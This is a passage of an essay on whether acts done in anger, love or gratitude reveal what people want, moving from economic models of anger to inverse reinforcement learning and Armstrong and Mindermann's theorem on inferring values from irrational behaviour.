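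In *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise* (2003), David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Peter Salovey found that participants blamed a man less for smashing a car window in uncontrollable anger than for doing it deliberately. But they praised a man about equally for giving his jacket to a homeless person, whether he was overcome with sympathy or had calmly decided to. The researchers' explanation was that people assume others would rather be without their angry impulses but are glad of their sympathetic ones. If so, the two emotions seem naturally different because of a guess about which impulses people endorse. That guess is probably right more often than not, but angry people can differ in whether they endorse their anger.

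### Aristotle's hasty servants

Aristotle's classic account of anger as a disturbance is more favorable to anger than Russell's example. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that losing control through anger is less disgraceful than losing control through bodily appetite. An angry man, he thinks, listens to reason but mishears it, like "hasty servants who run out before they have heard the whole" of an instruction, or dogs that bark at a knock before looking to see whether it is a friend. When reason or imagination leads him to believe he has been insulted, he concludes, as if by reasoning, that he must fight such a thing, and boils up at once, whereas appetite moves him as soon as he learns that something is pleasant.

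Aristotle has three further arguments. First, anger is more natural than a craving for excess, and so more pardonable. He illustrates this with a man who, as his son dragged him out of the house, asked him to stop at the doorway because he had dragged his own father only that far. Second, angry people act openly, while people driven by appetite scheme. Third, people who act in anger feel pain as they do so, whereas people who commit wanton aggression enjoy it.

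The argument from nature is weak, as the joke about the doorway suggests. The argument from pain is more useful because it gives a way to tell an outburst from sadism, a distinction Russell draws. This test is imperfect, since Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that anger also brings some pleasure, from the hope of revenge. An angry person may therefore look forward to striking a blow even if it hurts them to do it.

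The comparison with servants fits Harriet well. She was right that Alice was defying her, but she acted before considering that Alice was ten and that she had resolved not to hit her. Still, anger can respond to reason even if it sometimes does so imperfectly. In an earlier book of the *Ethics*, Aristotle praises the man who is angry "at the right things and with the right people", when he ought to be and for as long as he ought, so he thinks anger can be appropriate or inappropriate, depending on the occasion. Other emotions can be hasty too. When Harriet promised the pony out of tenderness, she was right that Alice longed for one, but she did not stop to consider the price.

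### Emotions in a utility function

Philosophers and ordinary speakers disagree about whether anger can be part of what a person wants, but economists can include anger, love or gratitude with little trouble. According to *Emotion Research in Economics* (2016), emotions were central to classical utility theory. Neoclassical economists then removed them almost entirely, and behavioural economists have since restored them.

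The simplest case is altruism. Gary Becker, who applied economics to family life, gave an altruist a utility that rises with another person's welfare. In a basic version:

*U* = own payoff + *a* × other's payoff

This is Russell's formula for Harriet and Alice, with *a* in place of the caring factor. The weight is fixed for each person and doesn't depend on what the other person does, so it fits a parent's love better than gratitude.

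Matthew Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, made the weight depend on intentions. Simplified, his idea is:

*U* = own payoff + *k* × other's payoff

Here *k* is positive if the person believes the other is being kind to them and negative if they believe the other is being unkind. Rabin measures kindness by comparing what someone gives with the range of what they could have given, so a small gift from a person who had nothing more to give can count as kind. If Daniel's *k* for Ruth is one half, he will give up to £50 to bring her £100. If he comes to believe that she has been cheating him, and *k* falls to minus one half, he will give up to £50 to cost her £100. Gratitude and resentment follow the same formula and differ only in the sign of *k*, much as Strawson would lead one to expect.

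Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, offer a formula for anger in particular. They begin with frustration, which they define as the gap, if there is one, between the payoff a person first expected and the best payoff the person can still get. In their simplest model, a frustrated person maximises:

*U* = own payoff − *θ* × frustration × other's payoff

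The number *θ* (theta) measures how prone the person is to anger. When the person is not frustrated, the last term is zero and they consider only their own payoff.

Suppose a proposer offers 2 units out of 10 to a responder who expected 5. The best the responder can now get is 2, so the frustration is 3. Accepting leaves the proposer with 8 and is worth 2 − *θ* × 3 × 8, or 2 − 24*θ*, to the responder. Refusing leaves both with nothing and is worth 0. The responder therefore does better by refusing if *θ* is more than 1/12.

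The result depends on what the responder expected, even though the offer is the same:

| Responder expected | Frustration | Value of accepting 2 | Refuses if *θ* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 − 24*θ* | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 − 8*θ* | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | No value is high enough |

In Battigalli and colleagues' formula, a responder who expected to get 2 never refuses it, however irritable they are. They take this idea from psychology, and quote Leonard Berkowitz's remark that people's hopes "are not dashed if they have no hopes". The idea is plausible for disappointment, but less so for anger. A tenant who knows that her landlord keeps every tenant's deposit is not surprised when he keeps hers, but she may still be furious because he ought to have returned it. The formula leaves this out because it includes only what she expected him to do.

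The simplest model also allows anger at people who have done nothing wrong. In an example based on the psychologist Nico Frijda, Andy the handyman has a bad day when he hammers his thumb, and he can then lash out at his apprentice, Bob. On a good day each gets 2. On a bad day Andy gets 1 and Bob gets 2 if Andy controls himself, and both get 0 if he lashes out. If bad days are rare, Andy's frustration on a bad day is close to 1, so controlling himself is worth about 1 − 2*θ* to him, and lashing out is worth 0. He does better to lash out if *θ* is above about one half.

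To rule this out, Battigalli and colleagues offer two other models, in which the weight on the other person's payoff depends on blame as well as frustration. In one, Andy blames Bob only to the extent that Andy would have been better off had Bob acted differently. Bob did nothing, so Andy leaves him alone, however high *θ* is. In the other model, blame depends on what one person thinks the other intended. Oddly, this means that in a bargaining game, a responder who is certain that the proposer planned a fair offer treats a greedy one as a slip, does not blame her and accepts it.

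### A finding or a bookkeeping choice

Once a person's utility includes a term for anger, an angry act that maximises that utility is rational by definition. Harriet's manager lowered her payoff, Alice was nearest, and in the simplest model a large enough *θ* makes shouting at Alice about the coat on the floor the best thing Harriet can do. Battigalli and colleagues mention a much grimmer case from David Card and Gordon Dahl (2011), who found that police receive more reports of men assaulting their wives when a local American football team loses a game it was expected to win. The model can represent this too, but nobody should conclude that such an assault is reasonable, or that the man's value for *θ* reveals how he wants to live with his wife.

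The theory can still be tested if each person's *θ* is fixed rather than chosen afterwards to fit each act. It predicts, for example, that raising a responder's expectations without changing the offer should produce more refusals. Battigalli (2021) describes an experiment designed to test the theory in a small version of the ultimatum game. The theory already has difficulty explaining behavior in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps 8 whatever the responder does. Accepting is worth 2 − 24*θ* and refusing is worth −24*θ*, so accepting is better by 2 for every responder, but about a third refused in the experiment by Yamagishi and his colleagues.

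Economists can discover whether anger depends on expectations or on blame, but they can't discover in the same way whether angry acts are rational. A model that treats every refusal as a lapse, and uses the same numbers to predict when lapses happen, predicts exactly the same refusals as a model that treats them as rational. The choice between the two makes no difference to prediction, but it matters for judging what is good for the responder or what the responder would ask a friend to help with.

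In the model, the responder has no frustration before the offer arrives and so gives no weight to the proposer's earnings. Once it arrives, the responder is willing to pay 2 units to destroy 8 of the proposer's. Battigalli and colleagues call the quantity that the person maximises a "decision utility". The term is apt because this utility ranks the options at the moment of decision and does not settle whether the earlier or the later ranking better represents the person's preference.

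The social theorist Jon Elster objected to counting emotions among the costs and benefits of a choice. In *Emotions and Economic Theory* (1998), he asks how an emotion and self-interest combine to produce a decision when they favour different acts. He argues that emotions change both how much a person gains or loses from each option and the person's ability to choose well among the options.

Elster imagines a man who wants to steal a library book and could buy a cheap pill that removes guilt. If guilt were only a cost, like a fine, he would gladly buy the pill and steal the book. Elster doubts that anyone whom guilt could deter would buy it, since taking it in order to steal would itself make him feel guilty. Gratitude seems similar. If Daniel is really grateful to Ruth, he will not want a pill that stops him feeling indebted to her, even though it would save him the price of a roof.

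Elster's distinction suggests a test for anger, which is whether a visitor in the kitchen changes how Harriet reacts when Alice refuses to do her homework. If anger has changed only Harriet's payoffs, she will take the visitor into account as accurately as ever and hold back if the embarrassment would be too great. If anger has damaged her ability to choose, the visitor's presence will affect her behavior less than her own values imply it should. Most people who lose their tempers at home don't do so in front of their employers, so the damage is seldom total. But many people also do things in anger whose harm they would have seen at once on another day. Anger evidently has both effects, and a formula with a single *θ* treats all of the damage to a person's ability to choose as a change in payoffs.

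Elster's objection is a reason not to treat anger only as a term in a utility function. It doesn't distinguish anger from love, because love also changes the person making the choice. For example, parents enraptured by their child's singing are poor judges of whether to pay for a conservatoire.

### Tempers that pay

The economist Robert Frank defended the emotions on different grounds in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He argued that people can benefit from having emotions that override calculation. Suppose Smith wants to steal a briefcase worth $200 from Jones. To get it back, Jones would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can steal it safely. If he knows that Jones would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves it alone, and Jones keeps both the briefcase and his earnings.

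Promises raise the same problem. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, retold in Prospect, a kidnapper wants to release his victim but fears that she will identify him. She promises not to, but he cannot believe her because she could break her word without consequence once free. Schelling suggested that she confess a terrible crime of her own so that each could inform on the other, but few victims have one to confess. Frank argues that emotions already bind people in such situations. In his account, as summarised in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), guilt restrains people when they would gain by cheating, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so harms them. Love can bind spouses in the same way, since a husband who stayed only while his wife was the best available option would be a poor person to build a life with.

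The argument works only if other people can recognise the disposition. If Smith can't tell that Jones is irascible, he steals the briefcase anyway, and Jones gives up $300 in earnings to get back something worth $200. Frank thought that faces and voices reveal it often enough, because strong emotions are hard to fake or hide.

Battigalli and colleagues prove a version of this point. In their small bargaining game, Ann can offer Bob an even split that gives them 2 each, or a greedy split that gives her 3 and him 1 if he accepts and gives both nothing if he refuses. If Bob is not prone to anger, he accepts the greedy split, so Ann proposes it. But if he is prone to anger and expects the even split, his frustration at a greedy offer is 2 − 1 = 1. Accepting it is then worth 1 − 3*θ* to him, where *θ* measures how prone he is to anger, so he is willing to refuse if *θ* is at least 1/3. Ann anticipates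 this and offers the even split, so Bob gets 2 instead of 1 without ever becoming angry.

But in another equilibrium, Bob expects a greedy offer, so he feels no frustration when he gets one and accepts it. His temper then gains him nothing. Battigalli and colleagues show that in two-player games where one player moves first and the other responds, a quick-tempered responder does at least as well in material terms as a calm one. Their result assumes that the players know each other's dispositions and correctly predict each other's moves, which are strong assumptions to make about Harriet and Alice.

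None of this shows that Jones acts rationally when he goes to court. Derek Parfit's reply to the philosopher David Gauthier also applies to Frank. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in the person's interest to have. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two men on a desert island who cannot deceive each other. The first keeps threatening to explode a bomb in order to enslave the second. The second man's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, and this works for a while. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut, and the second man knows that he means it. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for the second man to refuse to hand over the coconut and die.

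Gauthier revised his view to require that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats once saved the man's life, so the disposition has benefited him on balance, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. It remains absurd to die for the coconut. Perhaps the man can't overcome his disposition, and Parfit allows that this may spare him certain kinds of criticism, but it does not make his refusal rational.

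Parfit also gives an example involving love, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats have no effect on him. Taking the drug was rational, but while insane he beats his children because he loves them. The usefulness of his insanity does not by itself make the beatings rational.

*Emotions as strategic signals*, a review of Frank's theory, argues that Frank has to be read as accepting a form of Gauthier's view. If so, Parfit's reply applies to him directly. Frank can perhaps avoid it by saying only that a hot temper often benefits the person who has it, and that this helps to explain why people have one, without calling each angry act rational.

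Parfit's reply is also compatible with Jones being rational for a different reason. If Jones cares about money alone, he is foolish to spend $300 to recover a $200 briefcase. But if he has thought for years that thieves should not get away with it, and would pay $100 to see one convicted, going to court serves what he wants. His anger may be part of that concern, as Helm's account of caring would suggest. His act is then rational because he has that concern, not because a reputation for anger is profitable. Similarly, the loyalty of the husband who stays may have made him more attractive to marry, but if it is rational for him to stay with his wife now, that is because he loves her.

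### Love and gratitude going wrong

Acting out of love or gratitude often defeats what a person wants. This should not happen often if these emotions were, by their nature, part of the person's preferences.

Othello kills his wife because of a handkerchief and a liar's hints, and afterwards describes himself as one who "loved not wisely but too well". A lover who would not mind at all being replaced seems to lack something that love normally includes, so blaming the murder on jealousy does not clearly excuse love. Blaming jealousy, infatuation or possessiveness whenever a loving act turns out badly also risks making love innocent by definition. We could make anger innocent in the same way, by calling it indignation whenever it is justified and temper whenever it isn't.

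Suppose a young man who has been drinking knocks down a cyclist and drives home, and his mother tells the police that he was in all evening. Her lie may be wrong without being irrational. If she cares a great deal about her son and very little about the cyclist, it may serve her ends, and she may stand by it for the rest of her life. But suppose she most wants him to grow up and stop drinking. She knows that he changes only when he has to face what he has done, and that the police already have a photograph of his number plate. In that case, her lie will harm him more than the truth would. She has acted from love but defeated her own aim, much as Harriet does if she slaps Alice over homework and puts her off schoolwork for good.

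Gratitude is easier to exploit, because a person can deliberately do things to prompt it. While Daniel is convalescing, his acquaintance Colin brings him soup, admires his watercolours and keeps him company. Colin later asks him to guarantee a £30,000 loan. If Colin planned this from the start, there was no good will for Daniel to be grateful for. Even if Colin was sincere, £30,000 is a lot to risk in return for his kindness, which is no evidence that he can repay the loan. Daniel may sense all this and still sign, because refusing would seem mean.

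### Sorting by episode

Knowing which emotion a person acted on gives some evidence about whether the act was a mistake. Anger creates urgency and often aims at harm, and harm is harder to undo than a gift, so a randomly chosen angry act may well be a mistake more often than a randomly chosen grateful one. Nobody seems to have measured this. But a difference in how often two emotions mislead people is a difference of degree, and it doesn't tell us whether a particular act expressed what the person wanted. That depends on the details of the episode, and the mistakes described above are a guide to which details matter.

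Gratitude and anger can both fail at the first step by not fitting their object. Daniel's gratitude does not fit Colin, who is scheming, and anger does not fit a child who did not hear.

If the emotion does fit, its influence on the act must also be proportionate. The anger formula gives a rough way to compare cases. A responder who expected 5 and refuses 2 needs a *θ* of just over 1/12. One who expected 5 and refuses 4.90 has a frustration of only 0.10 and needs a *θ* of more than 9.6, over a hundred times as much. Even without knowing the correct value of *θ*, we can suspect that something other than the 10 pence moved the second responder. We can also compare cases within one person's life. If Harriet would pass over the same defiance from a niece, or from Alice on a Saturday, the slap gave the defiance more weight than she usually thinks it deserves. The formula can't supply the weight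 that it *should* have, which depends on what else the person cares about.

An emotion can be fitting and proportionate and still be irrelevant to the decision. Harriet's anger at her manager may be entirely justified, but it has nothing to do with the coat. Daniel's gratitude for the soup bears on whether he should visit Colin when Colin is ill, but not on whether Colin is likely to repay a loan. People sometimes miss this with love and gratitude because the person they feel warmly towards is also the one asking for something.

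The last consideration is whether the person, knowing how the emotion arose, endorses the weight it had. Endorsement can't decide the matter alone, because Huck disowned a sympathy that was guiding him well, and a jealous husband may be proud of his vigilance. It counts most when the other conditions hold and the remaining doubt is whether the emotion reflects what the person cares about or was just a feeling they had.

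It can also reverse the order that Russell's examples suggest. A father whose son died after a hospital ignored three warnings is still angry at the hospital eight years later. He directs his anger at getting the procedures changed, and he would think less of himself if it faded. A woman who has left a violent husband knows she still loves him, and has asked her sister to keep her phone in the evenings so that she won't ring him.

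## Inferring preferences from emotional acts

The woman may have called her husband most evenings before she asked her sister to keep her phone. Someone who saw only those calls would have thought she wanted him back, but her arrangement with her sister suggests the opposite. People weigh evidence like this all the time without much thought, but a programmer who wants a machine to do it has to spell out how.

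### From behaviour to rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and the machine searches for behaviour that gets a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour and searches for the reward function that best explains it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give reasons for wanting the reward function and not just a copy of the behaviour. For instance, a machine with a driver's reward function might drive better than the driver and cope with roads the driver has never seen.

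A reward function predicts nothing without some account of how the person turns it into action. If Harriet always took the best action, a single slap would rule out every reward function on which slapping is worse than holding back. Most researchers therefore assume that people usually choose well but sometimes slip. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the commonest version, called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

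*P*(choice) ∝ exp(*β* × expected utility of the choice)

The number *β* (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If *β* is 0, all options are equally likely, and as *β* grows, the best option becomes almost certain. In between, the odds of picking one option over another grow exponentially with how much better it is. If *β* is 1, an option that is better by 1 unit is about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative, and one that is better by 5 units is about 148 times as likely.

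### Anger in the planner or in the reward

As an illustration, suppose that holding back is worth 5 units more to Harriet than slapping Alice. With *β* at 1, she would slap Alice on fewer than one evening in a hundred. But suppose that after a late shift she slaps Alice on about three evenings in ten. An observer could explain the difference by changing either Harriet's reward function or the planner, the process that turns that function into actions.

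| Model of Harriet | *β* | How much better it is to hold back | Chance of a slap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Angry, with anger in the planner | 0.2 | 5 | 27% |
| Angry, with anger in the reward | 1 | 1 | 27% |

As with refusals in the ultimatum game, the two models predict the same acts but differ on how serious a mistake those acts are. If anger has lowered *β*, Harriet still much prefers holding back to slapping Alice, so the slap is a serious mistake. If anger has changed her reward, she wants to slap Alice almost as much as she wants to hold back, so she loses little by doing it. Robbie, the robot that serves Harriet's preferences, would go to some trouble to prevent the slap under the first model, but under the second he would have little reason to intervene unless he also considered Alice's preferences.

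People who build emotions into artificial agents have used both methods. The 2017 survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* lists one design in which anger sets how random the agent's choices are (the "temperature"), and others in which emotion changes the reward. These designs are engineering decisions, not discoveries about human anger.

An observer who misjudges how random a person's choices are may make only a small error. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the mistake only rescales the inferred reward, because choices depend on *β* multiplied by the reward. Halving *β* and doubling the reward leaves the predicted choices the same. But if Harriet's *β* falls only when she is angry, an observer who uses the same *β* for every evening will conclude that she cares less about Alice on Tuesdays than on Sundays.

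Randomness is also a poor model of anger. A lower *β* makes every bad option more likely, so it implies that anger makes Harriet more likely to promise Alice a pony as well as to slap her. It seems more realistic that anger makes her overlook Alice's pain, so that for a minute she plans as if the caring factor *C* in Russell's formula were zero. This would explain why she becomes more likely to slap Alice but not to promise her a pony. But a model in which *C* really does fall to zero for a minute predicts exactly the same acts, so the observer can't tell from those acts whether anger changed Harriet's preferences or only her planning.

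Emotion can also affect what a person believes. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) treats emotions as affecting actions indirectly, by helping to produce the goals and beliefs behind them. To infer an emotion from actions, an observer therefore has to know or infer the person's goals and beliefs for at least two consecutive steps. If anger led Harriet to believe that Alice was defying her when Alice had not heard her, the slap is evidence about that belief as well as about what Harriet wants.

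Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, treat emotion as a change in the weights on competing goals. Their simulated agent explores a grid while pursuing energy, safety and achievement. It has already learned how to act for any given set of weights, and a separate network learns which weights to use in each situation, with long-term survival as its only reward. The agent can learn to put energy first and then switch to achievement once no more energy is available. Liu and colleagues do not offer this as a complete model of human emotion, but it shows why the distinction between planner and reward is hard to draw. To someone who saw only the weights, the agent's preferences would seem to have changed, but the changes can also be described as a good way to pursue survival, which was its goal throughout.

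### The slap by Bayes' rule

Robbie may not need to settle all this to answer Russell's question, which was whether Harriet is a sadist. Bayes' rule tells him how far the slap should change his mind. Suppose, again with purely illustrative numbers, that one parent in a hundred is a sadist. On a tense evening, a sadist slaps the child with probability 0.5 and an angry parent who is not a sadist does so with probability 0.02. Then:

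- the probability that Harriet is a sadist and slaps Alice is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005
- the probability that she is not a sadist and slaps Alice is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198
- given the slap, the probability that she is a sadist is 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.0198), or about 20 per cent

The slap is 25 times as likely from a sadistic parent as from another parent, but other parents outnumber sadists by 99 to 1, so anger is still about four times as likely as sadism to be the explanation.

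Now suppose Robbie ignores anger and thinks a parent who is not a sadist would slap a child with probability 0.001. The same calculation gives 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 per cent. He now thinks Harriet is probably cruel, even though he saw the same slap and started with the same opinion of parents.

Harriet then apologises to Alice. If a sadist would apologise with probability 0.05 and any other parent with probability 0.8, the apology is 16 times as likely from a parent who is not a sadist. Robbie multiplies each of the two earlier products by the corresponding probability of an apology and divides as before.

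| | After the slap | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Robbie allows for anger | 20% | 1.6% |
| Robbie ignores anger | 83% | 24% |

The apology helps a lot even when Robbie has the wrong model of anger, but it does not fully correct his mistake. It helps only if sadists rarely apologise. A cruel parent may apologise to keep the peace, and if sadists apologised as often as everyone else, the first figure would stay at 20 per cent.

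A model that handles one slap well can still fail when there are several. Suppose Robbie sees slaps on three tense evenings, hears no apologies, and treats the evenings as independent. He becomes more than 99 per cent sure that Harriet is a sadist, but his model assumes that all parents who are not sadists are equally likely to lose their tempers. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of parents are not sadists but have short tempers and slap on 30 per cent of tense evenings, while the remaining 94 per cent slap on only 0.5 per cent of them. The average for parents who are not sadists is still about 0.02, so the probability of sadism after one slap is still 20 per cent. After three slaps it is only about 48 per cent, because a short temper explains them nearly as well. If Harriet is short-tempered and Robbie uses the simpler model, his error grows as he watches her for longer.

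### A gift treated as noise

Robbie has learned that anger can mislead him, but he shouldn't ignore everything people do under strong emotion. Suppose he sees Daniel, close to tears with gratitude, pay £6,000 for Ruth's roof. Beforehand, Robbie thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Daniel cared enough about Ruth to give up a great deal for her. Suppose the chance of such a gift is 40 per cent if Daniel does care that much and 1 per cent if he doesn't. Robbie should now be about 94 per cent sure that Daniel cares that much.

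If he treats the emotion as noise, he sets *β* to 0, which makes the gift equally likely whether Daniel cares or not, so his estimate stays at 30 per cent. When Ruth falls ill the next winter, he may not think it worth telling Daniel. This mistake is easy to overlook because it involves no accusation, but it discards the acts that are likely to provide the most evidence. Daniel could have sent flowers if he only wanted to look grateful, and people seldom become very emotional about things they don't care about.

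It would be better to discount some emotional choices and not others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried something similar with ordinary errors of reasoning. They trained language models on choices between pairs of answers, and arranged for three-quarters of the choices to favour the biased answer. A second language model estimated how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and the higher the estimate, the lower *β* was for that choice. On a test covering about thirty biases, the resulting model gave the unbiased answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training. Models trained with a fixed *β* did so about 1.7 per cent of the time.

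The improvement depended heavily on whether the second model could recognise the bias. Scores rose by over 80 percentage points where it was right more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point where it was right less than 55 per cent of the time. The model's task was also easier than Robbie's. One of the biases makes people think that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, but nothing comparable shows that £6,000 is too much to spend on a neighbour's roof. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism but reply that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally. There is much less agreement that gratitude makes people choose less rationally.

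### What the theorem shows

Robbie might hope that watching Harriet for long enough would make up for a poor model of her. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it would not. Their argument begins by giving the observer far more evidence than any real observer could have:

1. A person's *policy* specifies what they would do in every possible situation. Suppose that Robbie knows Harriet's policy perfectly, so that he can learn nothing more by watching her.
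2. A planner is anything that takes a reward function and produces a policy. It contains all the person's rationality and all their biases.
3. A planner and a reward function fit Harriet if, together, they produce her policy.
4. Choose any reward function at all. There is always a planner that fits it, namely one that ignores the reward and produces Harriet's policy regardless.
5. Harriet's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

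The proof takes two lines, and nobody would seriously propose a planner that ignores what the person wants. But other planners also fit Harriet's behavior, including some that make her look perfectly rational.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and merely goes through the motions |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to slap Alice and then wanted to apologise |
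| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything except what she does |
| A sensible account of her planner, reversed | A sensible account of her values, reversed | She wants Alice to suffer but is hopeless at arranging it |

The ambiguity in the table is more serious than ordinary ambiguities about rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change what the person prefers, and researchers can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a rational person in enough different environments. Considering more environments doesn't help Robbie, because Harriet's policy already covers them all. The ambiguity also matters a great deal to what he should do, since whatever course he follows, under some reward function he falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

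Scientists usually prefer a simple theory among those that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Any pair that fits Harriet can generate her policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The programs for the first three pairs in the table are hardly longer than that, so these pairs are among the simplest that fit. Reversing a sensible pair adds only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can hardly distinguish a loving mother from a hateful and incompetent one either.

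Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and they doubt that the person's policy determines all these details. They point out that thinkers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument about reversed values does not depend on it.

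Using a programming language in which the sensible pair has a very short name would avoid the result, but choosing that language requires already knowing which pair is sensible. Penalising slow programs does not solve the problem either.

Looking inside the person is more promising. In an example from the same paper, a woman playing poker has a strong hand, but her opponent, Bob, is betting so confidently that his may be stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to lose, because she is attracted to Bob and thinks he would be flattered to win, and his confidence has convinced her that his hand is better. Someone who could see how she reached the decision might know which it was, because in one case she considered the cards and in the other she considered Bob. A brain scan might similarly help to show whether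 Harriet overlooked Alice's pain or enjoyed it. But the observer would first need to know what the brain activity represents, and would still have to decide whether a concern that anger had pushed from her mind was part of what Harriet wanted at that moment.

### The random number and the insult

People do tell values from mistakes, and they often agree with one another, so they must be using more than observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra ingredient *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake that cannot be derived from behaviour alone. They compare their result to Hume's claim that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". Some of these assumptions seem too obvious to mention. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*,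 give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing.

Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* illustrates the idea with three versions of an experiment about prices. In the original, people hear a random number before they say what they would pay for something, and those who hear a high number offer more, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the second version, the seller either insults or compliments the buyer, and Armstrong is willing to bet that some people would pay more after a compliment. In the third, the buyers also know that the whole exchange, including what they decide to pay, will be broadcast to the world.

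If the offers shifted by the same amount in all three versions, Armstrong would still call the first shift a bias and the last perfectly rational, and he would put the one after a private insult or compliment somewhere in between. The size of the shift can't explain the difference, which he thinks comes from our ideas about what people care about. Being insulted relates to concerns we recognise in ourselves, and being insulted in public relates to them even more, but a random number in a quiet room has nothing to do with them.

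Armstrong suggests that rationality is largely a theory about what should not matter. He prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and the reverse at lunch, and nobody thinks this irrational, because we accept that the time of day can affect what one feels like eating. A commenter on his post points out that someone could, in principle, enjoy being influenced by random numbers and pay extra for it. We call anchoring a bias because we don't believe people have that preference.

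Armstrong's versions also differ in their consequences, so the comparison is less controlled than it appears. A buyer who offers an insulting seller less keeps money from someone who was rude and, if other people are watching, shows them that rudeness can lose a seller money. A reasonable person could want both results. In the version with a random number, there is no behavior to reward or punish.

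A fourth version, in which a different, polite seller offers the same mug after the insult, would help to separate these explanations. If the buyer still offers less, the anger has carried over, and most people would call that a bias. If the buyer offers less only to the person who was rude, it looks more like a preference about who gets the money. Observing more behaviour therefore helps, but only if the observer already assumes that people may reasonably care who gets their money and that random numbers are irrelevant to what a mug is worth.

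Observers don't always share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A neighbour who grew up believing in slapping might therefore see Harriet's behaviour as ordinary discipline, while another might see it as a lapse.

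### Simulating a mind like one's own

Russell is fairly optimistic that machines can learn what people want, because children already learn this with only a little guidance from biology. He thinks people have an advantage because they can use their own minds to simulate other people's without knowing how minds work. A child can notice that she would do what her mother is doing if she wanted a certain thing, and conclude that her mother wants it.

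This does not contradict the theorem, because the child uses her own planner and has to find only the reward. She was more or less born with the assumption that people's planners are roughly alike, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people must share assumptions of this kind. It's a good assumption because it excludes the possibility that the mother wants her child to suffer and always fails. Nobody who simulates another person imagines trying to achieve the opposite of what they want.

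Simulation is less reliable when the observer and the person observed are in different emotional states. Calm people underestimate how much anger will affect them, so a calm neighbour who asks himself what would make him slap a ten-year-old may conclude that only cruelty would. Alice may understand her mother better if she has ever thrown something at a friend and regretted it before it landed. But her memory of being furious doesn't tell her whether she wanted to hit the friend, because she remembers both wanting to and strongly wanting not to.

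### Inferring biases and preferences together

If a machine can't use its own way of planning as a model of a person's, its designers can give it several models to choose from. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases at the same time. They focused on the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. A person with this bias might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In their model, a delay of *d* divides the value of an outcome by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures the strength of the bias.

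In one example, a woman sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which takes her past a doughnut shop, and she goes in. If she had always preferred doughnuts, she would have gone straight to a nearer branch of the same chain. So she must prefer the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts once she was next to them. Another woman has similar tastes but knows she would be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. From her detour, the program can infer both what she wants and that she expects to be tempted.

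In another example, someone eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. A program that assumed that people make only random mistakes would infer that this person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. That is not much better than even, which seems about right given only three meals as evidence.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the two walks. Participants gave their highest ratings to the explanations that one woman had given in to temptation and the other had avoided it. However, they had already seen evidence that both women preferred the café, so they had less to infer.

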